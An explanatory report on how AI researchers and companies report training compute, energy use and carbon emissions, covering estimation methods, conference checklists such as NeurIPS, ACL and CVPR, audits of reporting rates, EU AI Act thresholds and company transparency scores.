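# Reporting training compute and environmental impact in AI research: the case for disclosure, comparability and burden

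## What does it mean to report compute, energy and carbon?

To train a machine-learning model, researchers run a program that repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs improve. This takes a great deal of arithmetic. The chips that do the arithmetic draw electricity, and the power stations that supply it usually emit carbon dioxide. Research papers almost always state the result of training, such as how often the model labels an image correctly. Compute reporting means also stating the amount of computation, electricity or greenhouse gas involved.

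A disclosure can be very short. McGinness, Pagendam and Offner (2026) report in one line beneath the abstract of *Beyond State-of-the-Art* that their study emitted a total of 2.49 kg of carbon dioxide. *Please Report Your Compute*, a 2023 opinion article in *Communications of the ACM*, asks everyone who trains models to publish the amount of computation they used. The case for doing so is that readers can then tell what repeating the work would take, who has the resources to do it, and how much of an improvement came from using more compute. Researchers also have little chance of reducing their emissions if they never count them.

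Critics object that the numbers are not comparable, because two teams may count different things under the same name, or do identical work on electricity from different kinds of power station. They also object to the burden, since the figures take time to collect and a company may not want competitors to see them. Henderson, Hu and colleagues (2020), who support reporting, also worried about the burden. In *Towards the Systematic Reporting of the Energy and Carbon Footprints*, they suspected that so few papers gave any data partly because it was troublesome to gather.

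### Counting the arithmetic

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Training compute is the amount of computation used to train a model, usually measured in FLOP. FLOP/s, often written as FLOPS, looks similar but measures speed, in FLOP per second. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), an online guide, converts FLOP/s to FLOP per hour for Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI training. At its top speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, an H100 performs at most about 3.56 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour.

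Profilers, programs that count FLOP while a model trains, often miss some operations and count others twice. Researchers therefore usually estimate the total, using one of two standard methods.

One is to count the operations that the model's design and its training data imply. Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the model first makes a prediction (the forward pass), which costs roughly two FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It then works out how each parameter should change (the backward pass), which costs about twice as much again. Two plus four makes six, and hence the rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for a database of AI models that this research institute maintains:

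training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens × epochs

When a network's design is irregular, one has to add up the compute layer by layer. Epoch AI does this for the model in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A forward pass takes 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP per token, and including the backward pass triples that. Training ran for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, so the total is about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The total also depends on counting conventions. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for any given token, only the active ones count. Some researchers count a multiplication plus an addition as one operation, which halves the total, while Epoch AI and chip makers count two.

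The alternative is to work from the hardware. Most training runs on GPUs (graphics processing units, which turned out to suit neural networks as well as video games), and one GPU in use for one hour makes one GPU-hour. Then:

training compute ≈ GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak speed in FLOP/s × utilisation

The 3,600 turns hours into seconds. Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches, and it is always well below 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* suggests 0.3 for large language models and 0.4 for other networks. In the institute's tests on single GPUs, utilisation ranged from 30% to 75%. For example, iGPT-L, an image model from 2020, took about 2,500 days of GPU time on Nvidia's V100. With a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 0.3,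 this gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The peak speed has to match the number format used in the run, since chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers.

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when the paper gives enough detail, since estimating compute from hardware and training time nearly always requires a guess about utilisation. The hardware method is easier for complicated designs, and it needs only the type of chip, the number of chips and the training time, which any author should have to hand. Papers often omit even these. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) includes a hand check of 240 language-processing papers that report using GPUs. Only 92 of them (38%) give any indication of how much the GPUs were used, such as a running time or a number of runs. Readers cannot estimate a paper's compute from the name of its GPU alone. *Please Report Your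 Compute* sets a stricter standard, under which even hardware and training time are no substitute for a figure in FLOP.

### From arithmetic to carbon

Energy is power multiplied by time. A device that draws one kilowatt for one hour uses one kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on a household electricity bill. For a training run, the time is already known in GPU-hours, but the power is less obvious. Manufacturers give each chip a maximum, 700 watts for the H100, but a chip does not draw its maximum all the time, so the calculation needs the average over the whole run. Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, logged the power of one server's GPUs several times a second while they trained a model. Each GPU averaged more than 600 watts during active training and dropped to little more than 100 whenever the program paused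 to save a copy of the model.

The building uses electricity too, mostly for cooling. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the amount that its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.2 means that for every kilowatt-hour that goes into the computers, the site consumes another 0.2. Epoch AI assumes 1.08 for models from 2025, on the basis of Google's disclosures. The Texas data centre where Morrison and colleagues trained most of their models quoted them a figure between 1.1 and 1.2. So:

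energy (kWh) = GPU-hours × average power per GPU (kW) × PUE

The last step depends on where the electricity comes from. Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour, measured in grams of CO₂-equivalent (CO₂e), which converts other gases such as methane into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. Henderson and colleagues give 820 g for coal and 24 g for hydroelectric power. Both figures cover the full life of the power source, including construction and waste. A grid that mixes the two falls somewhere in between.

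emissions = energy × carbon intensity

The result is the part of the run's carbon footprint that comes from electricity. Making the chips and buildings causes further emissions, called embodied emissions. Estimates of these are rough because GPU manufacturers do not publish the data.

### One run in every unit

Suppose a team trains a model on eight GPUs for 250 hours. Each chip peaks at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about the same as an H100, reaches 35% of that on average, and draws 0.5 kW. The data centre has a PUE of 1.2.

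| Quantity | Calculation | Result | What can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 8 GPUs × 250 hours | 2,000 | Method, chip |
| Training compute | 2,000 × 3,600 s × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.35 | about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP | Method |
| Energy | 2,000 × 0.5 kW × 1.2 | 1,200 kWh | Method, chip, data centre |
| Emissions, clean grid | 1,200 kWh × 30 g | 36 kg CO₂e | All of these and the grid |
| Emissions, dirty grid | 1,200 kWh × 600 g | 720 kg CO₂e | All of these and the grid |

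Counting operations provides a check on the compute figure. If the model has one billion parameters and the team trained it in a single pass over 420 billion tokens, the count is 6 × 10⁹ × 4.2 × 10¹¹, which also comes to about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. If the two estimates differ widely, something in the description of the run is wrong or missing.

The number of floating-point operations (FLOP) needed to train a model depends on the model's design, its size and the amount of data. The same training job on a newer chip needs the same number of operations, but it takes fewer GPU-hours and probably less electricity. GPU-hour figures are therefore of little use for comparing two papers unless both name the chip, and one method can use less FLOP than another but more kilowatt-hours.

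The twentyfold gap between 36 kg and 720 kg comes entirely from the grid, not from the method or the hardware. Morrison and colleagues report a gap of this kind between two versions of OLMo 7B, a language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. One used 149 megawatt-hours (a megawatt-hour is 1,000 kWh) on a supercomputer that runs on hydroelectric power, and they put its emissions at zero. The other used less electricity, 114 megawatt-hours, but emitted 70 tonnes. The zero leaves out life-cycle emissions, which at 24 g per kWh for hydroelectric power would have come to about 3.6 tonnes. Time of day can matter too. Henderson and colleagues found that experiments in California emitted about a third less by day than by night because of solar power.

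A paper that reports only kilograms of CO₂e combines the effects of the method, the chip, the building and the local power stations in one number, and readers cannot separate them. If it also reports the energy, PUE and carbon intensity, readers can recalculate the emissions for any other grid.

### What the number includes

Everything so far concerns a single training run, but a research project contains many, because researchers try out settings, restart runs that crash and drop ideas that do not work. The final run produces the model in the paper, while development compute is all the computation the project used, including the final run. Which figure is relevant depends on the question. A reader who wants to reproduce the model needs the compute for the final run, and someone who wants to know how much compute the research used, or how much carbon it emitted, needs development compute.

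A whole project can use far more compute than its final runs. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) added up the GPU-hours behind Olmo 3, a later family of models from the Allen Institute. The final runs used 1.49 million of the project's 8.34 million GPU-hours. The other 6.85 million, or 82%, went to experiments and failed runs. The total excludes another 4.9 million GPU-hours that the team used to generate artificial training text on a different kind of chip. They listed those separately because an hour on one chip is not equivalent to an hour on the other.

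Readers can't assume that this share holds for other projects. For the earlier OLMo models, the experiments before the final runs emitted 159 tonnes and the final runs 312 tonnes, so experiments made up about a third of the total. (*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* gives the earlier share as about 50% of total compute, but that is the ratio of experiments to final runs.) Morrison, Smith and Strubell attribute the rise to longer pipelines. A modern language model goes through several stages of training after the first and largest one, and each stage needs its own trial and error. Experiments took up 68.5% of the GPU-hours in the initial stage and more than 91% in all the later stages.

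Whoever asks for a number therefore has to set a reporting boundary, a rule about which activities and equipment count. *Please Report Your Compute* recommends the FLOP of the final run as the main figure, but notes that counting the earlier experiments would be more rigorous, but harder. The 2026 form for CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, has one optional part for the compute used to train and evaluate the final model and another for the whole project. The 0.5 kW in the worked example covers only the GPU, but the server also contains ordinary processors, memory and network cards. Morrison, Smith and Strubell multiply GPU power by 1.74 to account for these before applying the PUE, which raises the estimate for the example run from 1,200 kWh to about 2,090 kWh.

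### Who sees the number

The meaning of disclosure can also depend on who receives the information. The most open kind appears in the paper itself. *Causal Edit Serialization* (2026) ends with a checklist on which authors must say whether they describe the computing resources for each experiment. Its authors answer yes and point to an appendix that lists GPU types, approximate running times, GPU-hours and the fees they paid to use other companies' models, and they note that the totals omit some preliminary experiments. Anyone can read this, use it to plan a replication, or dispute it.

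CVPR required authors to submit its form but promised that only the program chairs would see the data. The organisers publish only aggregated results, so that nobody can identify a particular submission. Keeping the data from reviewers protects authors who fear that a large or small compute budget will count against their paper. However, readers cannot learn from the published data how much compute a particular paper used. The organisers can still study whether authors with more hardware get better reviews, which is one of their intended uses for the data.

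A regulator is a third possible recipient. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company has two weeks to notify the Commission's AI Office once a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP, according to a law firm's summary, WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). That threshold is about four thousand times the compute of the run in the worked example. The company must also keep a record of how it made the estimate, and the annex to the European Commission's guidelines (2025) offers the same two methods that researchers use, estimating from the hardware or from the architecture. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the total includes the main training run, the generation of synthetic training data and later fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts a model already trained on a large general body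 of text.

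## What do research conferences ask for, and do authors comply?

Machine-learning researchers publish mostly at annual conferences, so conference organisers set the rules on reporting compute for most of them. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, covers the whole field. ACL Rolling Review handles peer review for the natural language processing (NLP) conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics. CVPR, the computer-vision conference, introduced a separate compute form in 2026. All three require authors to respond to a question about compute but let them do so without giving a figure.

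### The NeurIPS checklist

Every NeurIPS paper must include a checklist of 16 questions. Authors answer each with yes, no or N/A and justify the answer in a sentence or two. If the checklist is missing, the organisers reject the paper without a full review.

In the eighth question of its 2026 template, NeurIPS requires authors to say whether they provide, for each experiment, "sufficient information on the computer resources" needed to reproduce it. The resources listed are the type of processor, memory and execution time. Authors should say whether the processors belonged to their own cluster or a cloud provider, give the compute for each run and estimate the total. They should also disclose whether the whole project took more compute than the experiments in the paper, for instance because some runs failed.

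The item on the whole project requires only a yes or no, so an author who writes that preliminary experiments used additional compute has complied. Readers still can't tell whether those experiments added 5% to the compute of the final runs or, as with Olmo 3, used more than four times as much as the final runs.

The meaning of N/A is also unclear. In the general instructions it can mean either that a question does not apply or that the information is not available, but under the compute question it means only that the paper has no experiments. An author who ran experiments but kept no compute records could therefore follow the general instructions and still answer the compute question incorrectly.

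Reviewers see the checklist answers and treat them as one factor in their assessment, and NeurIPS publishes the final checklist with the paper. Authors may answer no if they justify it. NeurIPS (2026) repeats in its handbook for authors and reviewers that answering no is typically not a reason to reject.

Four years earlier, in 2022, the NeurIPS wording was softer on compute and stronger on carbon. NeurIPS asked whether authors had included "the amount of compute and the type of resources used", and said that ideally they would give figures for each run and for the total. It also encouraged authors to use a CO₂ emissions tracker and suggested three, including CodeCarbon, which estimates emissions while an experiment runs. Elsewhere, the checklist listed the environmental impact of training huge models as an example of harm that authors might discuss.

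The 2026 checklist contains neither the tracker nor that example. The conference's Code of Ethics, which is part of the handbook, still covers environmental harm. In it, NeurIPS expects researchers to consider whether their work will produce substantial amounts of greenhouse gases, but does not expect them to report how much.

### Question C1 in the ACL checklist

Authors who submit to the NLP conferences fill in ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist*. In question C1, those who ran computational experiments must say whether they reported "the number of parameters in the models used, the total computational budget" (GPU-hours, for example) and the computing infrastructure. The budget should cover "all experiments, not just the final runs", and authors without exact numbers can give an estimate. C1 therefore covers development compute, which NeurIPS authors only have to acknowledge.

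An author who answers yes must point to the section of the paper that holds the information, and an author who answers no must explain why. The organisers desk-reject submissions whose authors systematically do neither. As at NeurIPS, answering no with a proper reason is not grounds for rejection.

C1 is flawed because a single answer covers three different things. An author who states a model's parameter count and names the GPU but never added up the GPU-hours has to answer yes or no for all three together, and will probably choose yes. A reviewer who sees that answer can't tell whether the paper contains a compute budget.

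C1 does not mention energy, although an older checklist did. In 2021, the *Reproducibility Checklist* of NAACL, the association's North American conference, let authors report either the average running time of each model or its estimated energy use. The program chairs of the next NAACL helped to write the current checklist, which mentions environmental impact only as one example of a risk that authors might discuss.

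At first, only the review process used the checklist answers. On 11 June 2025, ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that organisers would publish each accepted paper's checklist as an appendix, starting with EMNLP 2025, another of the association's large conferences. Authors already risked desk rejection for misleading answers, and the organisers hoped they would think harder about the questions once colleagues could read their answers.

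### The CVPR form, part by part

CVPR authors fill in a Compute Reporting Form, a PDF separate from the paper, and submit it with their supplementary materials. The form has five parts.

| Part | What authors enter | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hardware Specifications | The main hardware used; in a mixed setup, the configuration used most | Mandatory |
| 2. Task and Compute Reporting | Compute to train and evaluate the final model and the strongest baseline (the best competing method), with performance figures | Optional |
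| 3. Additional Computational Details | Compute for the whole project, including failed attempts | Optional |
| 4. Training logs | Anonymised records from Weights & Biases, a service that logs training runs | Optional |
| 5. Verification and Submission | Confirmation, and a space for comments | Mandatory |

The organisers estimate that the mandatory parts take about five minutes. These parts cover only equipment, so an author can complete them without reporting GPU-hours. For the optional parts, the organisers accept approximations based on cloud bills or cluster logs.

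CVPR requires authors to submit the form but lets them decline even the hardware questions. Three weeks before the deadline for supplementary materials, it clarified that authors who could not or would not share data should still submit the form and give their reasons in the comments. Acceptable reasons included lack of time, commercial secrecy, competition and institutional policy.

The clarification lets only the program chairs see the forms, but the author guidelines also give access to a Compute Reporting Committee that works separately from peer review. The organisers delete the link between each form and its paper six months after the conference.

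CVPR offers three awards to encourage authors to report more than the minimum. The "Efficient CVPR" badge and the "Compute Gold Star" recognize efficient work within a task category and are open only to authors who complete parts 1 to 3. The "Compute Transparency Champion" award also requires the logs in part 4. The committee judges efficiency with measures such as compute per improvement in performance, which it calculates from the figures authors report.

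### What authors report

Five groups have counted what papers report. Henderson and colleagues drew 100 papers at random from NeurIPS 2019, and *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarises their counts. *Position*, a 2026 paper by Chiu that argues for routine carbon reporting, compared that sample with 1,000 papers from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). ICML is similar to NeurIPS in scope, and its 2024 guidelines asked the compute question in the same words NeurIPS used in 2022. McGinness and colleagues used a language model to answer a fixed list of questions about each of the 5,285 papers in the main track of NeurIPS 2025.

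The NLP study, *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, also used a language model to pick out GPU names and numbers from 13,921 papers at ACL, EMNLP and NAACL between 2020 and 2025. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method on 6,517 papers from eight conferences between 2022 and 2024, and also asked 229 first authors what hardware they had actually used. Foundation models are large general-purpose models that other people adapt.

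| Audit | Papers | Compute or hardware | Energy | Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henderson and colleagues | 100, NeurIPS 2019 | 17% some compute metric; close to half give running time and hardware type | 1% | 0% |
| Hao and colleagues | 6,517, 2022–2024 | 16.5% number of GPUs | not counted | not counted |
| Chiu | 1,000, ICML 2025 | 57.3% | 9.0% | 5.9% |
| McGinness and colleagues | 5,285, NeurIPS 2025 | about 40% | not counted | about 1% mention any environmental impact |
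| NLP study | 13,921, 2020–2025 | 49.6% GPU model; 38.5% model and number | not counted | not counted |

Carbon figures are rare by every count, and the rate at NeurIPS has hardly moved. If 1% of NeurIPS papers had given a carbon figure in 2019, a random sample of 100 would have contained none about 37% of the time, so the zero from 2019 and the 1% from 2025 are compatible with no change. The 2025 figure is also generous, because McGinness and colleagues told the model to answer yes if a paper considered environmental impact in any way, even without a number.

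Chiu's carbon figure for ICML is higher, but the slides for the paper are inconsistent. The chart shows 5.9% of papers reporting carbon data and 1.4% reporting all three of compute, energy and carbon. The text beside it gives 5.9% and 1.8%, while the headline gives 1.8% as the share of papers that report a carbon footprint. Since the chart and text agree on carbon, the headline most likely uses the figure for all three by mistake. It is unclear whether 14 or 18 papers reported all three, but this makes little difference to the argument.

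If 59 papers gave a carbon figure and at most 18 gave carbon, energy and compute details, then at least 41 of the 59 left out energy, compute details or both. Readers of those papers lack some of the numbers they need to interpret the carbon figure.

It is hard to believe that ICML authors were six times as likely as NeurIPS authors to write about emissions in the same year, so the counting methods probably differ. A model used to scan thousands of papers may miss a line in an appendix, and a loose search can count papers that discuss carbon without reporting their own emissions.

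McGinness and colleagues tested their method by running eight language models on the same 200 papers. Agreement among the five strongest was more than 90%, and they used the smallest of those five for the remaining papers. But they didn't compare the models with human readers. High agreement also means little for a rare category, since two models that always answered no would agree perfectly. The rate for 2025 is probably between 1% and 6%.

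How much compute reporting has risen depends heavily on the baseline. Chiu compares 57.3% in 2025 with 17% in 2019. But close to half of the 2019 papers reported running time and type of hardware, which together are most of what a reader needs to estimate GPU-hours. Chiu's slides label the 2025 category "compute metadata" without defining it. If it includes hardware and running time, the fairer comparison is between nearly half in 2019 and 57.3% in 2025, though these figures come from different conferences. The 40% that McGinness and colleagues found at NeurIPS 2025 would then be a decline from nearly half. None of these percentages could reach 100, because some NeurIPS and ICML papers are purely theoretical.

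NLP provides the clearest evidence of change because one team applied the same method to six years of papers. The share of papers naming an identifiable GPU model rose from about 30% in 2020 to 57% in 2025, and the share also giving the number of GPUs rose from about 15% to 49%. Two annotators first read 120 of these papers and agreed almost perfectly on which ones contained usable hardware information. On 400 hand-labelled papers, the language model used to extract the details scored 0.88 out of 1 for getting both the GPU model and the number of GPUs right, on a measure that penalises misses and false alarms alike.

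Most of the 400 came from EMNLP 2025 papers whose authors had answered yes to C1, which the team could see because the checklists were public by then. The team therefore tested the method less on papers whose authors say little about hardware.

Even a complete hardware description does not satisfy C1. In the team's hand check, 38% of GPU papers gave some sign of usage. If that share is typical, only about one NLP paper in five contains any clue to its consumption.

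### Do the reported numbers match what authors used?

Only Hao and colleagues asked authors directly how many GPUs they had used. For 140 papers, they could compare the GPU count in the paper with the one its first author gave. The two matched in 54 cases. The author reported using more GPUs than the paper stated in 65 cases (46%) and fewer in 21. Some respondents had left experiments out of the paper. Others had run experiments on several setups and described only the one used for most of them. The team recruited through university mailing lists and social media and paid $20 per response, so the respondents may not be typical authors.

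The 16.5% in the table needs a correction, but the paper does not allow a precise one. In 288 of the 312 surveyed papers, authors told the team how many GPUs they used, but the software found a number in only 116. The paper also reports that two researchers found a number by hand in 172 papers, which would mean that the software missed about a third of them. But 172 is exactly the number of papers in which the software found nothing (288 minus 116), and the hand counts for GPU type and GPU-hours match the software's missing cases too. These look like counts of missing papers mislabelled as counts of papers with data. If so, readers cannot tell how much of the shortfall comes from the software missing information and how much from authors leaving it out.

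### Does more compute help a paper succeed?

CVPR's organisers want to know whether authors with more computing power do better, since a strong link could support government programmes that give poorer institutions access to computers. Two of the audits have already looked for that link.

Hao and colleagues report that authors with more GPUs had higher acceptance rates and more citations. The citation claim is better supported, though citations rose only modestly with the number of GPUs and more clearly with total computing speed. The acceptance claim covers eight conferences, but the team had only 613 rejected and withdrawn papers, all from ICLR. For the other seven conferences, they had no such papers to compare with the accepted ones.

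The NLP study, which covers citations and awards, measured each paper's largest stated GPU setup by multiplying the number of GPUs by the peak speed of each. Between 2020 and 2023, the best-equipped fifth of papers accounted for 84–90% of the reported computing power but received only 27–32% of the citations. Of the papers in that fifth, 14.5% were among the most-cited tenth for their year and conference, compared with 9.1% of the others.

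The team then compared papers of the same year, conference and topic, adjusting for the number of authors and organisations involved. Papers with ten times the computing power ranked 3.5 percentage points higher in citations within their topic and year (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.8). On a ranking that compares papers across a wider field, the difference was 1.3 points and could have been due to chance. On the team's main measure, computing power explained less than half a percent of the variation between papers, so the link is probably real but weak. Most of the highly cited papers were outside the fifth with the most computing power.

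Neither result can show what extra GPUs would do for a given team, because a group with 64 GPUs usually also has more colleagues, better-known authors and a research topic that attracts attention. When the NLP team controlled for the authors' earlier citations and the standing of their institutions, the advantage shrank from 3.1 to 2.7 points on the same set of papers, but such controls can't account for differences that nobody recorded.

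The measure is also loose, because eight GPUs have the same computing power whether they run for an afternoon or for three months.

The citation analysis is also limited because it includes only papers that state both the model and the number of GPUs. The NLP team found that authors from companies, international teams and large collaborations were about as likely to disclose their hardware as anyone else, which is some evidence against the suspicion that industry hides it. Authors with very large or very small budgets may still disclose less often, but the team couldn't rule this out because the hardware used in the other papers is unknown.

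The NLP study also cannot show whether compute affects acceptance, because it contains only accepted papers. It could even understate the benefit of compute. If reviewers favour large experiments, a paper with modest hardware has to be better in other ways to be accepted, so the accepted ones would collect more citations than modest-hardware papers in general.

CVPR's form removes that last problem, because the organisers also hold data on rejected submissions. But if acceptance rose steeply with the number of GPUs, the data would not settle why. Reviewers may be rewarding large experiments as such, or authors with more GPUs may run more thorough tests and write better papers. Both explanations would produce the same correlation, but they call for different remedies. Reviewers never see the form, but they can read the paper's hardware section.

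Organisers could separate the two by hiding the hardware details from a random half of the reviewers and comparing the scores. NeurIPS program chairs already run randomised experiments on peer review each year.

### Optional, compulsory and unchecked questions

Encouragement alone has produced very little disclosure. NeurIPS recommended CO₂ trackers in 2022 and named free tools, but three years later only about 1% of its papers mentioned the environment at all. Authors who publish a carbon figure mostly leave out the numbers that would make it usable.

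Where authors must answer a question about compute but may answer no, about half the papers now describe some hardware. The checklists may well have contributed to this. Hao and colleagues found that conferences which enforce compute questions tend to have higher reporting rates. But such conferences can differ in other ways, and the NLP figures rose while researchers at all the conferences were turning to larger models. Reporting also varies among conferences that share a checklist. ACL, EMNLP and NAACL have used the same questions for most of the period, yet 54.8% of EMNLP papers name a GPU model and only 31.1% of NAACL papers do.

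These questions have not produced the quantity they ask for. C1 calls for the total budget, but authors mostly give the name of a chip. The likely cause is a lack of checking. Organisers can easily see whether an author filled in the box, but someone has to read the section behind a yes to see whether it contains a budget, and reviewers with many papers gain nothing by doing so. Since EMNLP 2025, outsiders can check instead by comparing each published answer with the text of the paper. The 2025 figures are the highest in the NLP series, but the series was already rising, so one year can't show whether publishing the answers made a difference.

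A reporting requirement like CVPR's should produce a response for nearly every paper, provided that few authors use the opt-out, but those responses will mostly describe equipment. Reporting the amount of compute is voluntary, and the organisers' efficiency awards will appeal most to teams that used little, so the optional data will probably understate how much compute computer-vision research uses. The comments may be more informative, because authors who decline to share data explain there whether the obstacle was time, secrecy or an employer's policy.

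## What do AI companies disclose about their models, and what does the law require?

Conference authors have to answer a question about compute, but a company that releases a commercial model usually publishes a blog post and a model card, a document that describes the model and its test results, and decides what to include in them. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) examined what developers had disclosed about 754 well-known models released between 2010 and early 2025.

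Before 2019 no developer published a figure for energy or emissions, although 17% released enough information for outsiders to estimate one. Direct disclosure peaked in 2022, when developers of 10% of that year's models gave some environmental figure. It then fell as companies turned research models into products, and by early 2025 developers of most new models published neither a figure nor enough information to estimate one. Over the same years, language-processing researchers named their hardware in a growing share of their papers.

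Luccioni and colleagues also looked at usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models and publishes its traffic. Of its 20 most used models in May 2025, only Meta's Llama 3.3 70B came with environmental data. For three others, the developers had released enough information for an estimate. Models with no disclosure handled 84% of the traffic, measured in tokens. OpenRouter mostly serves software developers, so its traffic is a poor guide to what the general public uses.

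### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most detailed comparison of what companies disclose is a yearly score out of 100, most recently published in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's main model: 34 about the resources used to build it, 30 about the model itself and 36 about its use. They contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of these wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores or release more information, which raised the average by almost ten points.

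Nine of the questions concern compute, and companies earned an average of 26% on them. IBM and Writer, which sells AI tools to businesses, got full marks. The other 11 averaged 12%.

| Has the company disclosed... | Companies earning the point, of 13 |
|---|---|
| who owns the computers? | 9 |
| the carbon emissions of the final run? | 3 (IBM, Writer, Meta) |
| the compute of the final run? | 2 (IBM, Writer) |
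| the compute including experiments? | 2 (IBM, Writer) |
| the energy used in the final run? | 2 (IBM, Writer) |
| the water used in the final run? | 2 (IBM, Writer) |

Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI each earned one compute point, for disclosing that they train on their own machines. Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral and OpenAI earned none.

In 2025 Wan and colleagues began giving the point to companies that say they lack the information and name the supplier that has it, so a point does not always mean that the company published a number. Writer rents its computers from cloud providers and may have earned some of its full marks this way.

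The average score across all 100 questions fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new questions, reworked 36, making several stricter, and kept nine unchanged. They also scored some companies for the first time. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven did worse, including Meta (60 to 31) and OpenAI (49 to 35), while IBM rose from 64 to 95. Even for these nine, the differences in score reflect changes in the questions as well as in the companies' behaviour.

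Cases where a company stopped disclosing information it had previously reported are better evidence of growing secrecy. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported 6 × 10²³ FLOP, 570,000–760,000 kWh and 2–300 tonnes of CO₂e for its model. For its 2025 model it gave none of these figures and referred instead to its cloud providers' sustainability programmes. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025.

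Wan and colleagues also count Meta's hardware disclosure as a regression, because the company used to state how many GPUs it had and now gives only their type and the total GPU-hours. But GPU-hours are more useful for estimating compute. Meta reports 7.38 million H100 GPU-hours for its Llama 4 models. At the 30–50% utilisation that Epoch AI considers typical of large training runs, this comes to 0.8–1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Readers can therefore estimate the compute to within a factor of two, although Meta earned no point for disclosing it.

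### Reported, estimated or unknown

Epoch AI records training compute for the models it considers notable, including those that improved on the state of the art, were highly cited or cost more than a million dollars to train. Our World in Data's chart *Notable AI models* uses these records and marks whether each figure came from the developer or from Epoch AI. In December, Ritchie (2026) reported in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that half of the notable models are missing from the chart because researchers could not estimate their training compute. Most of the figures in the chart are estimates. None of the leading models has a figure from its developer, and almost none of those from the past year has an estimate either.

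Epoch AI grades its estimates by how far off they might be. Each grade corresponds to a 90% confidence interval, a range meant to contain the true value nine times out of ten.

| Grade | Possible error either way | Typical evidence | Range if the estimate is 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | A technical paper that gives the number of chips and days | 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Likely | 10 times | A detailed leak, or an engineer's remark on a podcast | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ |
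| Speculative | 31 times | The compute of other models with similar abilities | 3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁶ |

The top of a speculative estimate's range is therefore nearly a thousand times the bottom. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, is in this group because Epoch AI had to rely on second-hand reports about its hardware and training time. The grade is set by the least certain of three figures, the model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so the compute figure is sometimes more certain than its grade.

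When Epoch AI knows almost nothing about how a company trained a model, it can still estimate the training compute from test scores. It fits a curve to the scores of models with known compute and reads off the compute that a model with the new score would probably have needed. It warns researchers not to use these estimates to study how compute affects performance, because they already assume a relationship between the two. But such research is a main reason for wanting compute figures. Bachler (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want transparency* that outsiders need them to tell how much progress comes from extra compute and how much from better methods.

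Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists 33 models that were probably trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which developers have to notify the EU. Some entries are based on test scores. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer has to notify the EU about a model near this threshold.

### The most detailed disclosures

A few developers have published much more, although their figures cover different things. They include the French AI company Mistral, the international research collaboration that released the language model BLOOM in 2022, and Google, which has published figures for Gemma, a family of models that anyone can download.

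| Model or product | Published emissions (CO₂e) | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 24.7 tonnes, or 50.5 tonnes | Electricity for the GPUs during training; the larger figure adds idle equipment and hardware manufacture |
| Early OLMo models | 312 tonnes, plus 159 tonnes | Final runs, then experiments |
| Gemma | 1,248 tonnes | Training of the model family |
| Llama 3.1 | 11,390 tonnes | Training of three models, at the average carbon intensity of the local grid |
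| Llama 4 | 1,999 tonnes | Training, on the same basis |
| Mistral Large 2 | 20,400 tonnes | Training and 18 months of use together, including hardware |
| Gemini apps | 0.03 grams per typical text prompt | Use only |

The OLMo researchers separated experiments from final runs and also estimated water use and the emissions from making the hardware. Mistral's 2025 life-cycle study is similarly broad, but it combines training and use, so readers cannot extract a training figure to compare with Meta's. This disclosure did not help Mistral in the transparency index, because Wan and colleagues scored a newer model, Medium 3. *From Cradle to Cloud* (Lambert and Luccioni, 2026) reviewed papers and technical reports on AI's environmental footprint and found that differences in scope make the results hard to compare.

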